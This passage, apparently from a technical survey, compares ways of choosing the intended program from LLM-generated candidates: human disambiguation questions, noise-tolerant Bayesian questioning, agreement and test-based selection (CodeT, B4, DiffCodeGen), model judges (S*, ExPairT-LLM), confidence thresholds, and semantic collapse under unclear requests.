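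In the human study, 11 university students worked on 240 of these requests. None were studying computer science or had ever used SQL, the language of the queries. On average, 2.5 students looked at each request and answered 1.84 questions each, using databases of about eight records. They picked the right output 72% of the time. A batch of 30 requests took one to two hours, or two to four minutes per request. Some students found the work boring, and a few questions required tiresome arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456.

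After combining their answers, APEL selected the right query for 75% of the requests, up from 59% for Codex alone. The original experts' queries were also right 75% of the time. These percentages are lower than in the simulation partly because Zhong and colleagues used a stricter standard. Two of them answered APEL's questions themselves, discussed their disagreements and compared the results with the experts' queries. They corrected 61 of the 240 queries, where they judged their own answer clearly better, which left the experts right on 179, or 75%. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

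The equal scores therefore don't mean that the students were as skilled as database experts. The experts had written their queries without a model's suggestions, and had favoured short, plausible ones because the models of the time often failed on complicated ones. A typical mistake of theirs was a query for the youngest person that returned only one name when several people tied for youngest. The standard also came from people using APEL, so it may have missed mistakes that APEL's questions don't expose. Still, the study shows that people who could not have read the queries improved considerably on the model's first choice.

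### Choosing a described behaviour

Each question from Socrates, the system in *Choose, Don't Label*, covers a whole class of inputs. A *precondition* describes the inputs, and several *postconditions* describe possible results. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? In a valid question, every candidate program satisfies exactly one postcondition, so any answer separates the candidates that match it from those that don't.

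Socrates scores a question by subtracting a penalty for complexity from its pruning power:

score = pruning power − λ × complexity.

Pruning power is again the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would remove. Complexity depends on the size of the logical formula, for example how many separate conditions it contains, and λ controls how much readability matters. In the running example, "the list contains a repeated value" is easy to understand but separates only C from the other behaviours. A precondition that separates all four would have to require that the order in which values first appear, the order in which they last appear, and ascending order all differ. Most people would probably rather look at the input [3,1,3,2] than at that precondition.

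Socrates finds the precondition first and then the postconditions, because searching for them together would take too long. For each pair of candidates, it works out conditions under which their outputs always differ. It combines these into a short precondition that separates as many pairs as possible. It then groups the candidates by their behaviour under that precondition and merges the groups into at most four, keeping them similar in size and easy to describe. GPT-4o translates the logical conditions into ordinary language. Nothing formally checks the translation, so a mistake in it could lead even someone who knows exactly what they want to answer wrongly.

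Searching for a good precondition is worth the effort. When Socrates instead used any condition that separated two candidates, its preconditions were a third shorter, but it needed twice as many questions.

The benchmark had 157 tasks in transforming tables, restructuring JSON data, editing images and searching for images. Each pool of candidate programs contained the intended one, and a computer answered every question correctly. Socrates found a program equivalent to the intended one in every task. Two earlier methods that ask about particular inputs, SampleSy and LearnSy, succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and JSON tasks. SmartLabel succeeded on 85.5% of the image tasks. These methods mostly failed because they stopped once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though the programs still differed on other inputs. Socrates also analyzes inputs outside such a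 set, but it follows loops only up to a limit, so the researchers checked its final programs by hand. It needed 5.6 questions on the JSON tasks, compared with 2.6 for SampleSy and 3.4 for LearnSy.

In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered both Socrates's questions and questions from SampleSy or SmartLabel, which asked for the correct output on one input.

| Kind of task | Correct, described behaviour | Correct, supplied output | Time, described behaviour | Time, supplied output |
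|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 s | 98.8 s |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 s | 70.5 s |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 s | 38.6 s |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 s | 21.2 s |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 s | 55.9 s |

The paper reports an overall improvement of 38% relative to the baseline of 64.1%, or 24.4 percentage points. This improvement was statistically significant. The difference in time was significant only for tables, where typing out the result was slow.

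Many of the errors participants made when supplying outputs were slips in carrying out the task. One participant miscounted the messages an address had received, and others overlooked a partly hidden bicycle in a photo. Picking from a list of outputs might have prevented some of these errors as well, but the study did not test this. It is therefore good evidence that choosing is more reliable than constructing an output, but much weaker evidence that descriptions are better than examples. The largest gains were on image tasks, which are also the least like ordinary programming.

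### Answering in words

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks questions in words when candidate programs disagree. It runs several candidates on generated inputs and clusters those whose outputs match. If there is more than one cluster, a model is given a program from each. The model analyses how the programs differ and what was unclear in the request, then writes questions. For a request to sort a list, it might ask whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes a new program. If all the candidates agree, the system asks no questions, even if they share a mistake.

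This method flagged 140 MBPP tasks as ambiguous and produced an average of 2.85 questions per task. With answers from ten participants, GPT-4's pass@1 on the full set rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. In a separate simulation where a language model answered the questions, the score was 78.7%. Both the participants and the model saw the tests that would later grade the program. This was meant to show them what the imaginary user wanted, but their answers could also pass on details from the tests that a real user might not have thought to mention.

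Because the model writes a new program, a good answer can lead to behaviour that no candidate had. But the new program is not guaranteed to follow the answer, whereas a candidate kept after a question about an output has already returned that output.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Under strict elimination, a single wrong answer eliminates the intended program. If the person with the browsing history accidentally clicks [1,2,3] instead of [1,3,2], only D remains, and they receive a program that sorts the history. They might notice the mistake when they review the program, but B, the one they wanted, has already been eliminated.

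The risk of at least one wrong answer grows with the number of questions. If each answer is correct with probability a and errors are independent, all q answers are correct with probability a^q. At 90% accuracy, the chance of answering three questions correctly is 73%. In the Socrates results, accuracy was 88.5% over an average of 4.4 questions, which gives a chance of roughly 58%. On the JSON tasks, Socrates's questions were answered much more accurately than SampleSy's, but there were about twice as many of them. The chance of no mistakes is about 25% for Socrates and 20% for SampleSy, so the extra questions cancel most of the advantage in accuracy.

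Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer can reduce mistakes. If the errors are independent, this raises the accuracy of each result from 90% to 97% and the chance of getting three in a row right from 73% to 92%, but it requires nine answers instead of three. Letting people skip a question takes less effort. Fakhoury and colleagues consider this option essential, because a skipped question removes no candidate programs, while a guess may remove the intended one.

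The tool can also lower the probability of candidates that contradict an answer instead of removing them. It multiplies each cluster's probability by the chance of receiving that answer if the cluster were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the person picks the right output 85% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 5% of the time. After the accidental click, the tool also asks about [6,4,6,5] and [9,7,9,8], which separate the four behaviours in the same way, and the person answers both correctly.

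| | A | B (intended) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 37.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| After the wrong answer | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 70.8% |
| After one correct answer | 5.4% | 60.7% | 3.6% | 30.4% |
| After two correct answers | 0.5% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 2.8% |

However, careful people also have to answer more questions. If the first answer had been correct, B would have reached only 85%, and a second correct answer would have raised it to 99%. Strict elimination would have finished after one correct answer.

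APEL updates its probabilities this way. Zhong and colleagues also estimated each student's error rate, without using the correct answers, from how well the student agreed with the other students and with Codex. Accuracy was 67% with strict elimination based on one randomly chosen student's answers, and 75% when all the students' answers were combined using the estimated error rates. Some of that improvement must come from having more answers, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

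Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show how to treat a problem with errors as one without them. Suppose there are N yes-or-no questions and exactly one answer will be wrong. The tool makes N copies of each candidate, each with the answer to a different question reversed. Exactly one copy of the intended program will match all the person's answers, and the tool only has to work out which candidate it is a copy of. This always succeeds if every two candidates differ on at least three questions. If two candidates differ on only two, reversing one answer in each can make their answers identical. In the shipping example, the candidate that exempts Norway and the one that exempts Sweden differ on only two questions, so the tool might have to repeat some questions.

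Choosing questions becomes harder too. A rule that removes as much probability as possible can waste questions on telling apart copies of the same candidate. Golovin and colleagues instead count only pairs of copies that belong to different candidates, and favour the question expected to break up the most pairs, weighted by probability. They prove that the average number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely copy.

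They also simulated noisy answers to questions about lotteries, to find out which of four economic theories best described a person's choices. Three common rules for selecting questions did worse than choosing them at random. Information gain did better than random selection. A faster version of their own rule beat information gain in one test and did slightly worse in another. Information gain may therefore be good enough in practice if the tool allows for wrong answers.

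*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when answers are noisy, some chance of error can remain even after every available test. Repeating a question helps even less if the mistake comes from a misunderstanding. The participants who answered 3 for [1,2,4,6] had apparently overlooked that the count starts from 0, and they would probably have answered 2 for [1,3,5] as well. A tool that treated those answers as independent would assign more and more probability to the wrong program. Asking a different kind of question might work better, such as whether the function should return 0 whenever 0 is missing from the list.

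## Letting agreement or a model decide

The procedure so far relies on a person to say which output is right. Researchers have tried replacing that person by trusting the behaviour that most candidates share or by having a language model choose the right output. Either way, a tool can return programs for thousands of requests a day with no human effort, but nobody has confirmed what each program should do.

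### Trusting the largest cluster

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on inputs written by a model, grouped them by their outputs, and selected from the largest clusters. MBR-Exec, from the same year, also favours the candidate whose results match the most other candidates' results. Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning follows the same rule but uses a solver to form its clusters.

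The rule assumes that correct programs agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. This is reasonable because correct programs can look very different but return the same outputs, while random mistakes produce many different wrong outputs. The assumption fails when many candidates make the same mistake. In the running example, the largest cluster is A, but the person with the browsing history wants B.

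Generating more candidates can make this worse. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of being correct, a 45% chance of following one particular misreading, and a 25% chance of making a mistake that no other candidate shares. Correct programs outnumber those that follow the misreading about 23% of the time in a pool of 10, but less than 4% of the time in a pool of 100.

### Adding generated tests to the vote

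CodeT (2023) also uses tests written by a model, each with an input and a predicted output. It groups candidates that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of candidates in each group by the number of tests they pass. A simpler rule, MaxPass, selects the candidate that passes the most tests. *B4* (2024) gives an example with four candidates and five tests:

| Candidates | Tests passed | MaxPass score | CodeT score |
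|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

MaxPass selects candidate 3, and CodeT selects candidate 1 or 2. No candidate passes all five tests, so either some tests are wrong or every candidate is.

The B4 method treats each group in turn as the correct one and works out how likely the other results would then be. For example, if candidates 1 and 2 are correct, tests 4 and 5 must be wrong. In measurements on HumanEval with five models, incorrect programs rarely passed incorrect tests, because the program and the test would need to contain the same mistake. B4 therefore gives a group a low score if treating it as correct would mean that many incorrect programs passed incorrect tests. It also favours larger groups, and in this example it agrees with CodeT.

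The paper also proves when the two simpler rules work. MaxPass becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but fails as incorrect candidates accumulate, because eventually one of them passes enough tests by luck. CodeT's reliability depends on how common the correct programs are. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct and pass eight tests, while 45% share a misreading and pass six. Their scores grow in proportion to 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 and 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, so a larger pool makes CodeT more likely to select a program with the misreading. If those programs pass only five tests, their figure falls to 2.25, and a larger pool helps CodeT select a correct program.

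The following table shows how often each rule selected a correct program from candidates written by Codex. It leaves out tasks where all or none of the candidates were correct.

| Tasks | Random choice | MaxPass | MBR-Exec | CodeT | B4 (three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 39.2% | 57.8% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 70.6–73.1% |
| APPS, introductory | 36.2% | 46.4% | 41.6% | 59.5% | 63.7–64.4% |
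| APPS, interview | 15.6% | 26.0% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 40.4–41.1% |
| APPS, competition | 7.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 23.1–25.2% |

On the competition problems, choosing the largest group was worse than choosing at random. Correct programs were rare, so the most common behaviour was usually wrong. These problems would be much easier for current models, but the same can happen on any task hard enough for the model.

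CodeT and B4 don't require people to write tests or answer questions. They are most likely to miss an error when the model misreads the task in the same way for both the tests and the programs. *B4* acknowledges that a model can write wrong tests that match its wrong programs, in which case each passed test looks like evidence that a wrong program is correct.

More exact arithmetic doesn't solve this. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculated each candidate's exact probability of being correct under B4's assumptions. At the default settings, this changed none of 2,421 selections on one set of archived results and none of 4,035 on another. In one contest task, 12 of 16 candidates passed only the first of 15 generated tests, and one candidate passed all 15. All 16 failed at least one of the benchmark's own tests, so no rule could have selected a correct program.

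### When agreement is a good guide

A cluster's size is a good estimate of correctness if the model produces each behaviour about as often as that behaviour is right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related condition that researchers can check without knowing the right answer. A model is *code-test calibrated* if the share of its programs that behave like a given candidate equals the probability that a set of tests written by the model accepts that candidate. Selecting by agreement among programs and selecting by tests should then work equally well.

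In experiments with ten programs and ten sets of tests per task, MaxPass consistently beat MBR-Exec across three models and three benchmarks. On a set of quantum programming tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 42% with a randomly chosen program, 47–48% with MBR-Exec and 49–54% with MaxPass. On BigCodeBenchHard, whose tasks involve many external libraries, CodeT scored 37–38% with the same model, compared with 37% for random choice. Even a calibrated model could be wrong, because its programs and tests could share a misreading of the task.

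Menet and colleagues also compare exact agreement with *partial agreement*, which measures the share of tests on which two programs give the same result. Two programs that agree on 90% of possible tests will agree on all of ten random tests only 35% of the time, so whether they are put in the same cluster depends heavily on which tests the tool uses. Partial agreement is much more stable. With m sets of tests, its signal-to-noise ratio is at least m² times that of exact agreement, or 100 times for ten sets.

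In the experiments, selecting by partial agreement generally gave better programs, but it makes rare differences look unimportant. Two tax calculations that differ only for people who moved abroad would count as almost identical, even though one is wrong for those people.

DiffCodeGen, the tool in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, uses partial agreement. The distance between two candidates is the share of fuzzed inputs on which their results differ. DiffCodeGen repeatedly merges the closest candidates until two clusters remain, then returns the most central candidate of the larger one. With the four lists in the running example, it would put A, B and D in one cluster and C in the other, then return an A program, which has the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster.

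With 18 candidates per task, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on LiveCodeBench from 64.6% to 73.2%, and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. The paper also compares DiffCodeGen with two methods that use a model during selection. In that comparison, none of the three methods receives the tests in the task descriptions.

| Model | One program | Majority vote | S* variant | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
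| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen came first on three of these models, and majority voting came first on the 14B model. DiffCodeGen's advantage in time and token use was more consistent. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes for the whole benchmark, compared with 9.9 hours for the S* variant. With the 7B model, it used 1.1 million input tokens instead of 27.2 million. The comparison provides little evidence about using a model as a judge, though, because the paper describes the S* variant as awarding points when two programs' outputs match, not when a model prefers one of them.

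### Having a model choose between outputs

Unlike a vote, a model judge can in principle select a correct program that is in the minority. *Oracle-Guided Program Selection from Large Language Models* (Fan, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMCodeChoice, a tool that finds distinguishing inputs, runs the candidates on them, and has a model select the correct output. The paper reports that models are better at selecting the correct output from several options than at producing it.

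To predict a program's output, a model has to work through every step without running any code, and one slip makes the answer wrong. To choose between two outputs, it may need to check only the part where they differ. For example, if the request is to sort 40 numbers from largest to smallest, the model has to place all 40 correctly to predict the output. But if one program's output starts with the largest number and the other's with the smallest, the model can choose between them by checking the first number.

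The method S*, from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S**, works as follows:

1. A model writes 16 candidates and revises each up to twice, using the results of the example tests in the task description.
2. The model writes some inputs, and S* clusters the candidates by their outputs.
3. For every pair of clusters, S* takes one candidate from each. The model writes inputs intended to separate the two, S* runs both programs on them, and the model uses the results to choose the better program.
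4. The chosen program's cluster gets a point. S* returns a random candidate from the cluster with the most points.

On LiveCodeBench, S* raised GPT-4o mini's score from 40.9% to 61.3% and o1-mini's from 76.5% to 85.3%. These gains include the effect of the revisions in step 1. Li and colleagues tested the selection step separately, with eight candidates per task. Averaged over four models, picking at random from the candidates that passed the example tests solved 53.8% of tasks. The share rose to 55.3% with generated tests, 55.7% when a model compared the code, and 57.5% with S*'s distinguishing inputs. Running the programs therefore improved the model's selection by only about two points.

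The judge also failed to select some correct programs. On CodeContests, a set of 165 difficult contest problems, o1-mini with S* solved 48.5% and would have solved 58.2% with perfect selection. S* therefore returned a wrong program for about one in six of the tasks for which it had generated a correct one.

### ExPairT-LLM's tournament

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *ExPairT-LLM*, also use pairwise comparisons, but they check the winning cluster before returning a program from it:

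1. The tool runs the candidates on five inputs written by a model and clusters them by their outputs.
2. For every pair of clusters, a model sees the request, the inputs and both sets of outputs, and chooses the set that fits the request better. The cluster with the most wins stays, and the tool discards the rest.
3. The tool takes the first program in that cluster and asks the model, for each of the others in turn, for a valid input on which the two differ. It runs both programs on any input the model proposes.
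4. If the outputs differ, the tool splits the cluster using that input and returns to step 2. If it finds no difference, it returns the first program.

Running the programs in step 3 exposes any false claim that two programs differ, but it can't reveal a difference the model missed. When one program was correct and the other was not, o1-mini found a separating input 72% of the time for candidates written by CodeLlama and 61% for those written by DeepSeek-Coder.

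The tournament can tolerate some wrong answers, because the correct cluster can lose a comparison and still finish with the most wins. But it requires more questions, since four clusters need six comparisons, while a person choosing from four outputs answers just one question.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the tool returns a correct program if the judge is always right, the pool contains a correct program, and every candidate is deterministic and stops. For a judge that makes mistakes, they give a lower bound on the chance that the correct cluster wins the tournament. The bound assumes that the judge picks the correct cluster with the same probability in each comparison, that this probability is above one half, and that the judge's errors are independent. The measured probability was 87% for CodeLlama's candidates and 96% for DeepSeek-Coder's.

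They justify treating the model's answers as independent by noting that it has no memory between calls. But a model that takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping first occurrences will probably prefer A to B every time.

These experiments used o1-mini as the judge and 25 candidates per task. The scores exclude tasks where all or none of the candidates were correct.

| Candidates and tasks | One program | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
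|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, HumanEval | 38.7% | 74.1% | 80.5% | 91.3% |
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 42.4% | 55.1% | 64.0% | 94.1% |
| Codex, MBPP | 54.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Codex, APPS | 25.8% | 50.2% | 54.3% | 81.4% |

Across all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by an average of 13.0 percentage points and CodeT by 16.6. Much of this advantage may come from the judge. CodeT and B4 used tests written by the same weak models that wrote the candidates, while ExPairT-LLM used a far stronger model as its judge. In another experiment, the same model wrote and judged the candidates. With o1-mini, the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, but that experiment did not include CodeT or B4.

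The improvement depended on both the judge's comparisons and the search for differences within the winning cluster. On HumanEval, replacing the comparisons with a rule that selects the largest cluster lowered the score by 24.6 points, and skipping the search lowered it by 7.7 points. On average, the tool asked the model 16.1 questions about outputs and 9.6 about differences between programs, out of a theoretical maximum of 300 each. A model can answer some 26 questions about one short function, but few people would.

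When a model judge works out the expected output instead of a person, no one notices if it misreads the task. Using a model judge can also hide the fact that none of the programs is correct. ExPairT-LLM's prompt allows only two answers, "Program 1" and "Program 2", so the model must choose one even if both are wrong. A person who can answer "none of these" could stop the process then.

### Returning only the clear cases

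A tool can return a program when most candidates agree and send the other requests to a person, who answers questions as before. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, by Ravuri and Amarasinghe, tests the first part of this. Its tool returns a program from the largest cluster if that cluster contains at least a share τ of the candidates, and otherwise returns nothing.

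Sampling more programs makes it less likely that an uncommon behaviour reaches the threshold by luck. If the model produces a behaviour with probability C, below τ, the chance that it makes up at least a share τ of n programs is at most

exp(−n × [τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))]).

With 100 programs and a threshold of 57%, a behaviour that the model produces 37% of the time has at most a 0.03% chance of passing. But the formula applies whether or not the behaviour is correct. If the model makes the same mistake 70% of the time, a larger sample makes the mistake more likely to pass.

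Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method on 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each task. A randomly chosen program was correct 34% of the time, and the largest cluster was correct on 49% of tasks. With a threshold that kept errors among the returned programs to 2%, the tool returned a program for 31% of tasks. A stricter threshold produced no errors but reduced this to 15%. The paper's headline figures, 36.8% and 15.6%, are slightly higher because they exclude seven tasks with more than one valid output.

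The 2% threshold therefore withheld many tasks on which the largest cluster was correct, and a person would have had to deal with those too. The measured error rates may also be too low. The stricter threshold accepted only about 33 programs, so finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure the errors, so the error rates would probably be higher on new tasks.

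A threshold that works for one model may not suit another. In a separate test, each model's threshold was set so that the tool returned as many correct programs as the model would normally produce in one attempt. The reported error rate among accepted programs was about 10% for GPT-4o, 13% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Menet and colleagues suggest another way to decide when to involve a person. They had a model revise its program over ten rounds, using either the benchmark's hidden tests or tests it wrote itself. The difference in final scores indicates how much the task description leaves unclear, which running code cannot resolve. The difference was about 31 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard and 16 on the quantum tasks, but close to zero on a set of LeetCode problems, whose descriptions include examples.

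A tool has no hidden tests for a new request, so Menet and colleagues estimate this gap from how often the model's last few programs behave differently from one another. The estimates were 27 and 12 points, fairly close to the measured gaps. A tool could ask the user for clarification when the estimate is high. But the reported figures are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method identifies the individual requests that need clarification. The method would also estimate a gap of zero for a request that the model misreads the same way every time.

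On HumanEval, Ravuri and Amarasinghe found only four wrong programs above the 2% threshold, and all four came from misunderstanding the request. When they added one clarifying sentence to each description, GPT-4o produced correct programs with high agreement. A user could have provided that information by answering a question, but the tool would have returned the wrong program without asking because the candidates agreed so strongly.

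## When the pool does not contain the intended program

A person's answers can only select among programs that a model has already written. If none of these is the intended program, the candidates may still disagree on some input, in which case the person gets a question and may notice that every option is wrong. But if all the candidates behave in the same wrong way, no input distinguishes them, so the person is not asked a question.

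### Candidates that disagree but are all wrong

The person mentioned earlier who wants to remove only neighbouring repeats might be cleaning up thermometer readings by dropping each one that equals the one before it. None of the eight candidates does this, so for [3,1,3,2] the right answer is "none of these". The tool can then ask for the correct output, add it to the request as an example, and have the model write new candidates. Without a "none of these" option, the person has to pick a wrong list, and the procedure ends with a program they didn't want.

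A question about [1,1,2] would not reveal that the intended program is missing, because the right answer leaves six candidates, all of them wrong. In this pool the omission is still discovered later, because the procedure also has to separate A from B, which can differ only on lists where a value reappears after a different one. On such a list, this person expects an output that contains a repeat, and none of the four behaviours ever returns one.

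A slightly different pool would give the person no warning. If the model had written no B candidates, the list [2,1,1] would separate the other three behaviours, since A returns [2,1], C returns [2] and D returns [1,2]. The person would correctly pick [2,1] and receive an A program, and only the final review of the code could catch the error.

A tool can reduce this risk by asking about an input on which all the surviving candidates agree, such as whether [3,1,3,2] should give [3,1,2]. Under the earlier formula this question has an information gain of zero, but the formula assumes that the pool contains the intended program. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, and that a missing program would match the survivors on half of such inputs. One confirming answer lowers the chance to 11%, and a second to 6%. Each check takes some of the person's time, and most will find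 nothing.

### Candidates that agree on the same mistake

*Semantic collapse* happens when repeated samples from a model all behave alike although the request allows several readings. This is harmless if the shared reading is the one the person wanted. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often the shared reading is wrong, which they call *detrimental* collapse. In one MBPP task, the function must find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Every sample from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the correct output in the task's tests is the largest whole number.

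They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B on 378 tasks from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 recent ones from LiveCodeBench. They also used versions of these tasks from two earlier studies, both co-written by Papadakis, that had deliberately made the descriptions unclear. The three MBPP versions had descriptions that were ambiguous, left out a requirement or contradicted themselves.

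To detect collapse, they sampled one program at a time and ran it on the benchmark's test inputs. As soon as a program behaved differently from the first, they stopped and recorded that the task had not collapsed. If ten programs in a row behaved alike, they counted the task as collapsed, and as detrimental if the shared behaviour failed the tests. Stopping early saves money, because a model that splits evenly between two readings of a task needs three samples on average to reveal both.

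With the original descriptions, all ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. With the unclear MBPP descriptions, the rate was 23–55%. Unclear descriptions made the models' programs 2.8 times as varied on average, but all ten programs still behaved alike on at least half of the unclear MBPP tasks.

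The table below gives estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs in a pool of ten, based on the published figures for GPT-4.1 mini. The middle column is 100% minus the other two.

| Tasks | Pool contains a correct program | Candidates disagree, all wrong | Candidates agree on a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| HumanEval, unclear | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| MBPP, original | 82% | 7% | 11% |
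| MBPP, ambiguous | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 41% | 26% | 32% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench, original | 38% | 29% | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench, unclear | 34% | 35% | 32% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, even the best possible questions, answered correctly, would have failed to find the intended program more than half the time. In somewhat more than half of those failures, the candidates gave different outputs, so a "none of these" option could have revealed that the intended program was missing. In the rest, the candidates behaved the same, so there would have been no question to ask.

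A program counts as "wrong" here if it fails the tests written for the original task. When a description contradicts itself, it doesn't show which of the two requirements the tests enforce, so a model may make a sensible choice and still fail. The high rate on contradictory tasks is therefore a poor measure of the model's skill, though it fairly reflects how often a person who wanted the original behaviour would get something else without being asked a question.

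The rates also depend on the inputs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's inputs with 1,000 that a model had helped to generate, detrimental collapse with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly on most of the unclear tasks, because the new inputs missed some differences. On the unclear LiveCodeBench tasks, detrimental collapse fell by almost half. Many of those pools contained programs that behaved differently but that the benchmark's tests had not separated. Better inputs would have produced a question in these cases, though the pool might still have lacked a correct candidate.

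### More samples and higher temperatures

The simplest remedy is to sample more programs or raise the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random. The following table shows detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1 mini on the original tasks. The default was ten samples at a temperature of 0.8.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% |
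| 5 samples | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 samples | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 25 samples | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

A single program always agrees with itself, so the first row is the share of tasks on which that program was wrong. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 10 helped considerably, but increasing it from 10 to 25 helped less and meant generating two and a half times as many programs. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced collapse by 3 to 8 percentage points without requiring more samples.

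A lower rate of collapse doesn't mean that more pools contain the intended program, because the new behaviour may be another mistake. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's pools with a correct program rose only from 46% with ten samples to 48% with 25.

Even when all the samples match, the model may have another reading that they missed. If it produces some other behaviour with probability ε, k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^k. This is the earlier formula for random inputs, with programs in place of inputs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that has a probability of 1%, a tool needs 299 samples, which Richter and Papadakis round to 300. The usual evidence is much weaker. If ten samples agree, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that all other behaviours together have a probability below 26%. With 25 samples, the limit is 11%.

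At the prices Richter and Papadakis give, 300 samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost about $391, compared with $13 for ten samples per task. They consider this prohibitive for a system that has to check thousands of functions. For a single important function, 300 samples would cost about a dollar, much less than a few minutes of a programmer's time.

The larger problem is that the formula describes how often the model writes each program, not which program the person wants. If the model writes the intended program once in a thousand attempts, a tool needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, and no number of samples is enough if the model never writes it.

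### Why clarification increased collapse

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations using ClarifyGPT's method, in which a model asks about differences between its candidates and then writes new ones. Another model, which knew the intended behaviour, played the user. The questions continued until all the candidates behaved alike. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Unclear tasks | Correct before | Correct at the end | Agreed on a mistake before | After one question | At the end |
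|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% |

Clarification produced more correct programs. It also produced more agreement on mistakes, because a conversation ends only when the pool has collapsed. Every task is then either correct or a detrimental collapse, so the two final figures in each row add up to 100%. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of wrong programs fell from 63.6% for a single sample to 48.7%. But at the start, many of the wrong programs came from pools whose programs disagreed, and by the end there was no disagreement left to serve as a warning.

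The questions also tended to miss the main problem, because they can only cover differences among the model's own candidates. Richter and Papadakis describe two wrong programs that differ in how they handle an unusual input. The question will be about that input, and answering it won't correct the more basic mistake. The same could happen to the person with the thermometer. If the pool contains only A and D candidates, the question will be whether to keep the original order. The person says yes, the next ten programs all keep first occurrences, and nobody mentions that only neighbouring repeats should be removed.

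### Correlated errors in human and AI programs

If one model never generates a program that matches the intended interpretation, another might, so one remedy is to fill the pool with programs from several models. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same issue with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

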